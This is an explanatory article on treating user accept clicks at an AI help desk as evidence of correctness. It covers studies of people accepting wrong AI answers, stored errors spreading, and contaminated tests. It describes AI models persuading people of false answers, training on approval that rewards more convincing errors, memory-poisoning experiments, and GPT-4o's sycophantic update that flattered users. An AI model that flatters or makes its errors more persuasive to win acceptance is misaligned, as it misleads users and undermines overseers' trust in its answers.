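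According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw and Nave gave half of the 450 participants in their third experiment a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on whether each response was right. These participants rejected 42% of the faulty advice, compared with 20% for the others. Because they received both the bonus and the feedback, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Feedback alone had a large effect in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, while ten cents alone had a smaller effect on the film questions, which suggests that the feedback mattered more.

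Help-desk users get some feedback, since an employee who follows the steps for replacing a phone soon learns whether they can sign in. But they may learn this after they have clicked to accept the answer, and it is less informative than being told by an experimenter whether the answer was right.

### When people are free to check

Jones and colleagues excluded participants who looked things up. An employee who doubts an answer can search the company's pages or ask a colleague, so experiments like this may underestimate people's ability to spot wrong answers.

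In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions each and let them consult a chatbot and any other source they liked. The chatbot answered three of the questions correctly and three incorrectly, with links to web pages. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, which hunted in Nepal and northern India, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito. A browser extension recorded which pages participants visited.

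These participants could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Yazan and colleagues estimate that the odds of a person choosing the chatbot's answer were about three times as high when it was right as when it was wrong. If users with this ability accepted 90% of right answers, they would accept roughly 75% of wrong ones. That is lower than the 90% expected from users who can't tell the difference, but higher than the 60% in the example.

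Most people checked either every answer or none. Of the 199, 82 visited ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. There was no detectable difference in how often people checked right and wrong answers. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. An accept click from someone who habitually checks is presumably better evidence that the answer is right than one from someone who never does.

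Visiting more web pages did not predict more right answers. People who generally consulted other AI tools got more answers right, although they may also have differed in other ways. Yazan and colleagues suggest that participants often stopped at the first page that agreed with the chatbot.

Half of the participants used a "warm" chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The warmth roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer. The effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, which Yazan and colleagues emphasise, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The data therefore fit the simpler explanation that warmth made people agree more whatever the chatbot told them. The effect across all answers was not significant either (p = 0.077), and another experiment could easily find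 a smaller effect.

If warmth works this way, clicks would be less informative. In the example help desk, doubling the odds of acceptance for both correct and wrong answers would raise the acceptance rate from 90% to about 95% for correct answers and from 60% to 75% for wrong ones. Overall acceptance would rise from 84% to 91%, but the correct share of accepted answers would fall from 85.7% to 83.5%. A manager watching the dashboard would see an improvement, and a model trained to win approval might well learn the same warm tone.

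An older study shows that people can miss errors even when they have good tools for finding them. In 2023, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, 2024) put 517 programming questions from Stack Overflow to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They found mistakes in 52% of its answers. Twelve programmers then compared some of the answers with human-written ones. The programmers could run the code and search the documentation, and all of them tested at least part of an answer, but they still failed to recognise 39% of the wrong answers as wrong.

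That model is long obsolete, and its error rate can't be used to estimate those of current models. The 39% is also a rough figure because it comes from only 56 pairs of answers. The programmers' reasons for missing errors may still apply. Seven of the twelve mentioned explanations that seemed logical and complete, and Kabir and colleagues noticed that the programmers often missed errors when checking them meant setting up a program or reading long documentation. Unlike help-desk users, the programmers also had a second answer to compare with the first.

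### What knowing the subject is worth

In one sense, people who know a field are better at spotting errors in it. For example, a technician who knows that the company locks accounts with no registered phone will immediately reject step three of the phone-replacement answer. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, 52% of the students who got no feedback and had the always-wrong adviser kept their right answer after a fluent argument against it. More than 80% kept it when they saw only a wrong answer with no argument.

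General expertise gave much less protection. Students' ratings of their own knowledge of physics, logic or probability did not predict who would resist a false argument, though a disposition to enjoy careful thinking modestly did. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between programmers' expertise in a topic and the errors they overlooked, but with twelve participants they could have missed a fairly strong one. In the chatbot experiment, participants who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with a wrong answer about it, whereas those who understood terms such as "hallucination" and "token" did better when the chatbot was wrong. Shaw and Nave also found that people who trusted AI more, and those less inclined to effortful thought, deferred to it more often.

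Knowing the particular fact at issue seems to protect people from accepting a wrong answer. An employee who is good with phones and has replaced several at home may still find step three natural, because deleting the old device first is harmless elsewhere. Someone who already knew the company's rule would have had little reason to ask. The people who ask a question are therefore mostly those worst placed to judge the answer, which is a problem for any system that takes its labels from them.

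People can be wrong even when they are confident. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who were at least 90% confident in an answer were wrong 45% of the time. The researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong, so this figure is much too high as a general estimate.

### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies with help desks of this kind in mind. They use "organization-backed" for systems that users reasonably take to be speaking for an organisation, such as a company's service chatbot or an employer's knowledge tool. They found few direct studies of such advisers in real settings. Most of the evidence comes from quizzes, search tasks and simulated advice, so nobody seems to have a good estimate of how often employees accept wrong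 answers from their own company's assistant. It is also unclear whether the company's name on the page makes people more trusting.

The review separates three things that a single click can't distinguish: whether users doubt an answer, check it, or rely on it. Nearly all of the studies measured reliance, but only two examined doubt, so researchers usually couldn't tell whether a participant who accepted a wrong answer had missed the error or had suspected a problem and accepted the answer anyway. People do sometimes follow advice they suspect is wrong. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, students got no feedback. They rated the always-wrong adviser as wrong more often than the always-right one, yet followed both about equally (89% and 90%).

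People tended to rely less on wrong answers when they were shown sources or could see inconsistencies. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without helping people check it. General warnings that the AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects, but telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising. Blanchard and colleagues also warn against using satisfaction as a proxy for good judgement, because in one experiment people found an AI search tool more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

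An earlier project had more success with explanations. For *Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability of Question Answering* (2022), Li, Sharma and colleagues collected about 9,400 judgements of answers to questions about Covid-19, a dataset they called FeedbackQA. The answers were passages from the websites of governments and the World Health Organization. Paid workers rated each passage on a four-point scale from "bad" to "excellent" and explained their ratings. Li and colleagues then trained a model on these judgements to rate new answers and write explanations. People who saw the model's explanations made better decisions about whether to accept or reject an answer.

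The ratings contained information about correctness. When the researchers used them to re-rank the system's candidate answers, the top answer was right 66.6% of the time instead of 64.8%. A ranker trained on a much larger set of ordinary question-answer pairs reached 66.0%, and one trained on both reached 68.0%.

These explanations probably helped because they assessed the answer, whereas an AI usually explains why its answer is right. One worker who rated a passage "bad" explained that it was about applying for a visa to work in a critical sector, which the question had not asked about. A comparable note on the phone-replacement answer would be that no company page supports step three.

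FeedbackQA's workers also had an easier job than most help-desk users. FeedbackQA asked them to judge the answers. These were genuine official text, so their typical fault was missing the point of the question. A careful reader can see that without knowing the subject, but cannot tell from the text that a step in an otherwise good procedure is invented. The results are good evidence that users' judgements can be worth collecting, and weaker evidence that users can catch a language model's errors.

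### From being persuaded to clicking accept

A company can't use the 73%, 48% or 39% from these experiments as its own false accept rate, because the researchers chose tasks that would mislead people in order to get enough convincing errors. Jones and colleagues picked questions that a test group answered correctly only 47% of the time, and told the AI to persuade people by any argument, including false ones. Marcoccia and colleagues used a model that failed on their film questions; three stronger models they tried often got most of them right. Yazan and colleagues had planned to take their questions from a public collection of AI failures, but newer models could already answer most of those, so the researchers wrote harder ones.

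False accept rates would be lower in everyday use than in an experiment built on convincing errors. A help desk's errors will include some that nobody would believe, such as instructions for software the company doesn't use, and the experiment leaves these out. The AI's unusually high error rate in the experiment does not by itself distort the false accept rate, which is the share of wrong answers that people accept.

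But other differences raise the rate. Participants in these experiments saw errors constantly, and many were warned to be careful. Employees whose assistant is right nine times out of ten have less reason to stay alert. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether an AI that was usually correct would reduce how often people say "I don't know" to the same degree.

Being persuaded is also different from clicking accept. Jones and colleagues made every participant choose between two answers and counted those who picked the adviser's answer as persuaded. A help-desk user can be convinced and close the window without clicking, or click without being convinced. If users rarely click, the accept rates for right and wrong answers both fall, but their ratio need not change. The ratios from the experiments are therefore a better guide to the value of a click than any single percentage.

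The timing of the click may matter more than any of this. None of the participants who heard a false argument about physics could try it out before answering. If the employee with one registered phone follows the five steps before clicking, the account locks at step three and the employee probably won't click at all. The false accept rate could be much lower than in any of these experiments when users try an answer first and its faults show up in use. When users only read an answer before accepting it, the experiments are the best evidence available, and they give little reason to expect that people will notice a plausible mistake.

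## How a wrong accepted answer spreads

If the employee with the new phone clicks accept and step three then locks the account, the employee learns that the answer is wrong, but the pair stays in the knowledge base unchanged.

From there the error can spread in four ways. The system can serve the same five steps to the next person who asks. It can show the pair to the model as an example when someone asks about a lost tablet, and the model can repeat the mistake in its new answer. Each person who sees the wrong answer can also click accept, which looks like fresh support. Finally, if the company builds its tests from accepted answers, the system will score a point each time it repeats the error.

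### The same error, served again

When the system stores a wrong answer, everyone who later asks that question gets it, but storing answers doesn't necessarily make them worse on average. Take the hard questions from the earlier example, which the system gets right 40% of the time. If the model wrote a new answer for every asker, 60% of the answers would be wrong. If the system instead stored the first answer that a user accepted for each question, only half of the stored answers would be wrong, because users accept wrong answers less often than right ones.

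But without a store, someone who asks twice or compares answers with a colleague may notice that the answers conflict. The store gives everyone who asks about a new phone the same steps for as long as the entry lasts. A better model might not help, because it might copy the stored steps even if it would have written the right ones by itself. When Wang, Qi and colleagues gave a model the stored answer to a repeated question, it mostly reproduced that answer.

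A wrong stored answer does more damage when the model has no other evidence for the right one. *MemDoctor* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted wrong values in the memory of a model that answered questions about long illustrated conversations. The wrong values raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited a record containing a planted value. The increase was 68 points when the memory contained no other evidence for the right answer, and 10 points when other records or images still supported it. Promoted answers tend to fill gaps in a help desk's documentation, so there will often be nothing else in the system to contradict a stored error.

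### Errors in answers to similar questions

The most detailed measurements of how stored errors affect new answers come from research on agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, often in several steps. Many agents store their past work and look up similar cases when a new task arrives. Like a help desk's store, an agent's contains past questions and answers and has a rule for what to keep, although no user clicks accept.

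*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared four such rules on three agents. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records, another plans a self-driving car's path for the next few seconds, and the third reads measurements of network traffic and names the type of attack, if any. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model now well out of date. Each agent started with 100 or 180 stored examples, worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks, and retrieved one to four past cases for each task.

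Under one rule the agent added nothing to the store, and under another it stored everything it did. Under a third, it kept only work that a language model judged good enough, and under the fourth, only work that agreed with the known correct answer. Xiong and colleagues call this last rule human evaluation, but they used the answer key to simulate the human.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed successfully, with the final number of stored cases in parentheses.

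| Storage rule | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed store | 16.9 (100) | 40.5 (180) | 60.3 (100) |
| Store everything | 13.0 (2,411) | 32.5 (2,125) | 60.0 (1,300) |
| Language-model filter | 31.4 (1,881) | 37.0 (1,161) | 60.7 (1,083) |
| Answer-key filter | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |

On hospital records, storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, and filtering with either the language model or the answer key helped a great deal. The other agents followed this pattern only partly. The driving agent was less accurate than with a fixed store when it stored everything or used the language-model filter, and it improved only with the answer key. For the network agent, the answer key added about three points, while the other three rules gave almost identical results.

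A filter can let in more wrong cases than right ones and still help. The language-model filter for the hospital agent added 1,781 new cases to the store, although the agent completed only about 750 tasks correctly in the run. At least 58% of the new cases were therefore wrong, and the filter must have passed at least 63% of the wrong work it judged. It was about as lenient as the users in the example help desk, who accept 60% of wrong answers. The agent was still nearly twice as accurate as it was with the fixed store.

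This result is encouraging for building a store from clicks, but the driving agent got worse with the same kind of filter. One possible reason for the difference is that the hospital agent writes database code. Wang, Qi and colleagues found that a model can learn table and column names from a stored query, even one that answers a different question. A badly planned path or a list of steps containing an error has no such side benefit.

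Xiong and colleagues also found that the more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. This was also true of the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Because this could simply mean that similar questions have similar right answers, they compared the driving agent with a version that retrieved the same cases but saw the correct path in place of the agent's own. The version with corrected examples did better from the start. When the agent stored everything or relied on the language-model filter, the gap widened over the run, as it would if stored errors were producing further errors. With the answer-key filter, the gap closed after about 2,000 tasks.

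Deleting entries gave mixed results. When Xiong and colleagues removed cases that the agent rarely retrieved, the stores shrank by 60% to 85%, and accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points. They also tried removing cases that the agent had retrieved at least five times with poor results on average. The same judge that had filtered the agent's work rated these results.

| Judge | Deletion | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
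|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | None | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Language model | Cases with a bad record | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Answer key | None | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Answer key | Cases with a bad record | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

Deletion helped all three agents when it relied on the answer key, but it lowered the network agent's score by more than seven points when a language model was the judge, probably because the model threw out useful cases. A help desk that retired entries with low acceptance rates would be closer to the agents with this weaker judge, since the people who accepted a wrong answer would also decide whether it stayed.

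The sizes of these effects are a poor guide to what would happen at a help desk. The hospital agent was wrong on most of its tasks, so a store of everything it did consisted mainly of errors, whereas a help desk that is right 80% of the time would start with mostly correct answers. A company also has no answer key for questions its documents don't cover. But the copying of stored errors should still happen at a help desk, because a model uses a retrieved entry in the same way whether a click or a filter added it. In the careless-acceptance test by Urban and colleagues, one model lost most of its gain from accepted pairs, which is consistent with this.

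*Arming Data Agents with Tribal Knowledge* (Agarwal, Biswal and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents that write database queries repeat their mistakes if they simply look up past work. In its example, a sales table has a "brand" column that is often empty, while the "name" column reliably begins with the brand, as in "Nike Air Max". An agent that uses the brand column gets the wrong total. When it is later asked about another brand, it retrieves a similar past question that doesn't indicate which column to trust. It uses the brand column again and also wrongly copies a product category filter from the old query.

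Agarwal and colleagues' measurements support a weaker conclusion. Looking up past work raised accuracy by at most 4.5 points across the tests. On one set of 101 questions, it corrected the answers to more than 5% of the questions and turned about 3% from right to wrong. The paper describes the 3% as a share of the answers that had been right, but subtracting it from the gains, as the paper does, only works if it is a share of all questions. In that case, looking up past work spoiled about one in nine of the right answers. Their own system, Tk-Boost, compares the agent's failed queries with correct ones and stores the lesson, such as "use name instead of brand", and when it applies. It raised accuracy on the same questions from 27.7% to 44.6%.

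One of the stores that Agarwal and colleagues tested contained only questions paired with correct queries, so stored errors can't explain all the damage. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts without memory but failed with memory. A language model compared the runs and traced 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. The item was wrong in 20% of all the failures. In the rest of the 52%, the agent had applied a valid item where it didn't belong, misused it, or missed a better one. At a help desk, even an accurate answer can mislead if the entry doesn't record whom it is for.

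### Errors that survive deletion

Suppose the model writes the tablet answer with the phone pair as its example, and advises deleting the old tablet before registering the new one. Another employee accepts the answer, and the system stores it. A technician then discovers the mistake in the phone answer and deletes that entry, but the tablet entry remains. If the system also condenses its stored answers into general rules, it may already have a rule to delete the old device first. The next time someone asks about a phone, the model can use that rule and repeat the faulty step.

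Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this cycle error reproduction. An agent infers a faulty rule from its past work and follows it on a new task. The record of that task then contains the faulty action, and the agent may infer the same rule from the record, even if someone has deleted the original. They write the probability that one round of rule-writing produces and stores such a descendant as

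$$q \cdot \alpha \cdot \eta$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the records the agent draws on include work done with a faulty rule in view, $\alpha$ is the chance that the new rule is then faulty, and $\eta$ is the chance that a faulty new rule gets into the store. If $q$ were 30%, $\alpha$ 50% and $\eta$ 60%, about one round in eleven would add a faulty descendant. In a system that admits rules by user clicks, $\eta$ would depend on the false accept rate. Deleting the original rule doesn't change the records the agent made under its influence, so it may do little to reduce $q$.

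Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested agents on simulated household tasks, online shopping and school science experiments over ten rounds of learning. In four comparisons, agents that wrote rules for each task and then discarded them did better than agents that stored them. On the household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded rules and 26.7% when it stored them. The more capable Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 96.0% of the time when it discarded rules and 92.7% when it stored them. These results show that storing rules can do harm, but they don't show that the harm came from earlier errors causing new ones.

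The direct evidence that wrong rules produce more wrong rules is weak. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou found that in most of six settings, rules with a suspect ancestor were more often suspect themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. However, a rule counted as suspect if the agent did worse on tasks where it retrieved the rule, which could also happen because those tasks were harder. They present the result as an association, not proof of cause. They also gave an agent deliberately wrong rules on 30 tasks. It succeeded on 20% of them, compared with 23% with no rules and 40% with correct ones. Wrong rules and no rules differed by only one task, so the clearest harm from the wrong rules was losing the benefit of correct ones.

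No matter how often errors reproduce, deleting one entry leaves the entries derived from it in place unless someone can find them. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) reports that errors in chatbots with long-term memory lasted several turns, mainly because the system saved them to memory. Repairing the memory removed more of the error than repairing the later questions and feedback it had affected, and only repairing both removed nearly all of it. Rewriting an entry may not remove the error either. *KEEPER* (2026) uses the term "self-consistency bias" for wrong claims that survive while a model repeatedly rewrites its own memory, and separately tracks claims that come back after a correction. The on-call assistant described earlier rewrites its own entries, so it could have both problems.

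### An entry that gathers its own support

Suppose 60% of readers accept the wrong phone answer. The system stores it after one click and shows it to 50 more people, 30 of whom accept it, which is enough to pass any small threshold. An administrator who sorted the stored answers by number of acceptances would find it well above a correct answer with nine acceptances from ten readers.

This is self-confirmation, in which a stored answer gains apparent support from acceptances it received only because the system displayed it. The system showed the answer to 50 people because one person had accepted it, and their clicks now make that first acceptance look well founded. An answer that the system didn't store can't gain support this way, however good it is.

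The system could detect this error from the same 50 viewings if it also counted the readers who didn't accept the answer. In the example, 10% of readers don't accept a correct answer and 40% don't accept a wrong one, so each missing acceptance divides the odds that the answer is correct by four, while each acceptance multiplies them by only 1.5. If readers' errors are independent, 30 acceptances and 20 missing ones leave less than a one-in-a-million chance that the answer is correct. If a dashboard reported only that 30 users accepted the answer, the entry would seem well supported, even though the full counts are strong evidence against it.

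A rule based on the acceptance rate would therefore work better than a count. If the system kept only entries that at least 75% of readers accepted, an entry with a true acceptance rate of 60% would have about a 1% chance of being kept after 50 viewings. The system would have to wait for enough viewings, though, because after only five the same entry would have a one-in-three chance of being kept.

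The rule also assumes that nearly everyone who is content with an answer clicks to accept it. If only one in ten of them did, readers would accept 9% of correct answers and 6% of wrong ones, and a 75% threshold would empty the store. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because over 50 views a correct entry would average 4.5 acceptances and a wrong one 3, too small a difference to tell them apart reliably.

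The acceptance rate can't distinguish a plausible wrong answer from a correct one, even when every reader gives feedback. If 90% of readers accept the phone answer, it collects 45 acceptances in 50 viewings, as many as a typical correct entry.

So far the example has assumed that earlier clicks don't affect later ones, but they might if the system displays them, for example as "accepted by 30 colleagues". In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik and colleagues (2013) tested whether earlier ratings affect later ones on a news site where users rated each other's comments. Over five months, they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. A fake positive rating made the next positive rating 32% more likely and raised the final score by 25% on average. A fake negative rating had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected it.

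If a displayed count had the same effect at the help desk, readers would accept the wrong phone answer 79% of the time instead of 60%, and the answer would pass the 75% threshold. The acceptance rate for correct answers is already 90% and has little room to rise, so the two rates would move closer together and each click would be weaker evidence that an answer is correct. The effect would probably be smaller among people who try the steps before they click.

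Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe this kind of feedback mathematically. In their model, an AI adviser and $N-1$ people all try to estimate the same quantity. Each person makes independent measurements, which would lead the group to the truth if it simply pooled them. Instead, the adviser combines the beliefs that people report, giving each a weight $\lambda_1$, and tells everyone the result. People then adjust their beliefs towards the adviser's with a weight $\lambda_2$. They treat the adviser as an independent source, although its estimate already contains their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group settles on a false value if

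$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

and reaches the truth otherwise. With 100 people, the condition holds as soon as both weights are above 0.1.

At a help desk, $\lambda_1$ would correspond to how much weight the system gives a click, and $\lambda_2$ to how much users trust a stored answer. The distance between the false value and the truth isn't part of the theorem, so a group could settle on a value that is almost right. Qiu and colleagues note that the model leaves out forces such as fact-checking, and that people may give each opinion less weight in a larger group. The model is more useful for explaining why more clicks need not bring more accuracy than for predicting what will happen at a particular company.

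All of this assumes that users click in good faith, but an open accept button would let someone plant false entries in the store.

### Errors in the test set

If developers use accepted answers as the ground truth for a test, the test will include the wrong ones. In the example where 85.7% of accepted answers are correct, a test of 1,000 accepted answers contains about 143 errors. A system that repeats these stored answers scores 100%. A system that answers all 1,000 questions correctly scores only 85.7%, because the test marks it wrong wherever the stored answer is an error.

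Ordinary test sets contain errors too. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that between 6% and 21% of the labels in several existing datasets were wrong, and that models could perform up to 15% better than their scores suggested. Human annotators made those mistakes, and a model loses points for answering correctly where the label is wrong. When the wrong labels come from the system's own answers, it gains points for repeating its mistakes.

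*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) shows that the effect can be large even when several people review every answer. Paid workers assigned labels such as "mistrust or skepticism" to 200 excerpts from conversations about health and Covid-19 vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted as ground truth if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by a language model, which they were free to ignore.

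Schroeder and colleagues then graded the models against each set of labels with F1, a score that penalises both missing and extra labels and is 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4's labels scored 0.47 against those from people who had worked alone, and the same GPT-4 labels scored 0.79 against those from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison.

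A majority of the unaided group chose only 40% of GPT-4's labels, while majorities in the groups that saw the labels chose between 81% and 87% of them. When the labels appeared already highlighted, the share that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38%. A company that waited for five acceptances might mistake this agreement for five independent opinions. Telling people that the labels came from an AI did not prevent the effect.

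These labels were open to interpretation, and people who worked alone often disagreed, so some suggestions may have helped annotators notice themes they would have missed. Whether an account locks is much less open to interpretation. Schroeder and colleagues also used general crowdworkers and suggest that experts might resist more. Still, like the assisted annotators, a help-desk user who clicks accept sees the system's answer before judging it.

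A contaminated test can also hide a decline over time. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) studied models that predict which intensive-care patients will die. If a model wrongly predicts death and doctors switch the patient from treatment to palliative care, the patient may die because of the switch, and the hospital's records will show a correct prediction. In simulations based on about 20 years of hospital data, models retrained every year on such records could become worse while their scores on the recorded outcomes stayed stable or improved.

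In most of these simulations, every false alarm became a recorded death, which Adam and colleagues describe as the worst case. They also varied the chance that an error enters the records, which corresponds to the false accept rate at a help desk. When people caught half of a model's errors at random, the model deteriorated considerably less than one that initially made half as many errors but had none of them caught. Users who reject even some wrong answers could therefore slow the decline, provided that their rejections are recorded.

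Companies also use tests to decide whether a change is safe to release. GenEdit, for example, runs a regression test before a person approves an edit. Suppose the help desk builds its regression test from accepted answers, and a technician corrects step three of the phone answer. The new steps don't match the stored ones, so the test wrongly reports that the correction broke a correct answer.

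## What happens when a model is trained to be accepted

If the company also trains its model on accept clicks, the clicks change the weights behind every later answer, including answers to new questions. Such training can make a model more accurate, but it can also make its mistakes harder to notice.

### From a click to new weights

Suppose the help desk gives an accepted answer a reward of 1 and any other answer a reward of 0. After each answer, the training program adjusts the model's weights, written $\theta$, by a small step:

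$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, $r$ is the reward, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta$, is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that probability fastest. A reward of 1 makes the answer more likely, a reward of 0 changes nothing, and a negative reward makes it less likely. Over many answers, these steps tend to raise the average reward. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own outputs.

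The same weights produce all of the model's answers, so a training update that makes one accepted answer more likely also affects similar answers. If users tend to accept numbered steps in a confident tone, the model will write more of them on every subject. The update formula includes the user's click but has no term for whether the answer was true.

A company with few clicks can train a second model to predict them, as Meta did with hearts, and use the predictions as the reward. The training program can then score answers that no user has seen. This reward model also makes mistakes, and the chatbot can get a high reward by writing the kinds of answers that the reward model overrates.

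### Two ways to raise the acceptance rate

If each accepted answer earns a reward of 1, the average reward is the acceptance rate, $A = p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0$. The table starts from the example help desk and shows two changes that would each raise this rate.

| | All answers correct ($p$) | Correct answers accepted ($a_1$) | Wrong answers accepted ($a_0$) | Acceptance rate ($A$) | Accepted answers correct |
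|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 90% | 60% | 84% | 85.7% |
| Better answers | 90% | 90% | 60% | 87% | 93.1% |
| More convincing errors | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 80.0% |

Halving the number of mistakes raises the acceptance rate by three points. The rate rises by six if the model makes just as many mistakes but they are more convincing. Training only on clicks would therefore favour more convincing errors, even though a click would then carry no information about correctness. The rate can also rise because users accept more of the correct answers, for instance when the model explains them more clearly, which would be a real improvement.

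Raising accuracy by one percentage point adds $a_1 - a_0$ points to the acceptance rate, which is 0.3 in the example. This difference shrinks as errors become more convincing. Once users accept wrong answers as often as correct ones, correcting a mistake earns no reward. Raising the false accept rate by one point adds $1 - p$ points, which is 0.2 for the help desk overall but 0.6 for the hard questions, where only 40% of answers are correct. Making errors more convincing therefore raises acceptance most on the questions that the model most often gets wrong.

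The effect of training depends partly on what the model can learn from clicks. Without a page on replacing a phone, the model could learn the right order of steps only if it sometimes wrote them in that order and users accepted that version more often. A confident tone is presumably easier to learn, because the same tone works for thousands of questions. Even without such training, models in the experiments described earlier talked many people into wrong answers.

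### Training on people who check the answer

Feedback that tracks correctness closely enough can improve a question-answering model. In *Simulating Bandit Learning from User Feedback for Extractive Question Answering*, Gao, Choi and Artzi (2022) tested this with simulated users. Their model answered each question by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. It received a reward of 1 if the phrase exactly matched the one an annotator had chosen, and −0.1 otherwise. On SQuAD, a public set of questions, a model that started with only 64 annotated examples improved from 18 to 81.6 on F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, up to a maximum of 100.

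Starting from 64 examples, the same method worked on three of the six question sets and failed on the others. On SearchQA, one of the failures, the score fell from 34.4 to 3.1. Gao, Choi and Artzi suspect poor labels, because a program had matched some of the questions to web pages and no one had checked the matches. They also reversed some of the rewards at random. Reversing 8% made little difference where learning had worked, but reversing 20% made learning fail on SQuAD for the model that started from 64 examples. A 20% reversal corresponds to users who accept 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Those users would still be much better judges than the ones in the example help desk.

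In a later study, *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers to ask questions they didn't know the answers to, about Wikipedia topics. The system either highlighted an answer in a paragraph or reported that the paragraph did not contain one. The worker then read the paragraph and rated the response "correct", "partially correct" or "wrong". After every 200 or so interactions, the researchers trained the model on this feedback and deployed the new version.

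Over nine rounds and 1,831 interactions, the share of "correct" ratings rose from 47.7% to 69.4%. To check whether workers had just become easier to please, Gao, Chen and colleagues brought back the original model in the ninth round without telling workers which version they were using. It got almost the same share of "correct" ratings as it had in the first round. They also measured accuracy separately. For some questions, the system asked the worker to find the answer instead of judging one, and two more people answered the same question. On these 869 questions, the model's F1 score rose from 39 to 67.

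Most of the gain came from learning when not to answer. The original model called only 5.5% of questions unanswerable, although the true share was between 35% and 40%. After training, its score rose from 12.5 to 74.1 on unanswerable questions and from 55.4 to 62 on answerable questions. A help desk would benefit from the same change, because the best answer to the phone question may be that no company page covers it.

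This is good evidence for learning from users' judgements, but those judgements differed from accept clicks. The system asked workers whether the answer was correct and showed them the evidence. The model could only copy a phrase from the paragraph, so it could not write a more persuasive explanation for a wrong answer. Even with this help, the researchers found that 18% of the feedback in a sample of 100 first-round interactions was noisy. They also point out that real users may put less effort into checking than paid workers do.

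### More accepts from fewer suggestions

The code editor Cursor has trained a model on actual accept and reject actions, and on a far larger scale. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $q$ is the chance that the programmer will accept, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

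$$0.75\,q - 0.25\,(1-q) = q - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on factors such as the suggestion's length. The method requires feedback on the current model's suggestions, not an earlier model's, so the company deploys a new version and collects data from it within about two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of opportunities to make a suggestion stayed the same, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the improvement would then have come from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected. That is useful because unwanted suggestions interrupt people's work.

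Cursor's result does not show that the accepted code was more often correct, because Cursor did not report whether the code worked. Programmers sometimes accept a suggestion before checking it, as the Copilot study found, and an accepted suggestion with a hidden fault gets the same reward of 0.75 as a correct one.

At a help desk, this reward would teach the model to withhold an answer only when users would probably reject it. A wrong answer that 60% of users accept has an expected reward of 0.35, so the model would keep giving it. The company could raise the acceptance threshold to 75% by setting the reward to 0.25 for an acceptance and −0.75 for a rejection. The same wrong answer would then have an expected reward of −0.15, while a correct answer that 90% of users accept would have one of 0.15. But a wrong answer plausible enough that users accept it as often as a correct one would still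 be rewarded. The scheme also needs users to reject answers actively, since a missing click at a help desk usually means very little.

### Ratings that reward a pleasant tone

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

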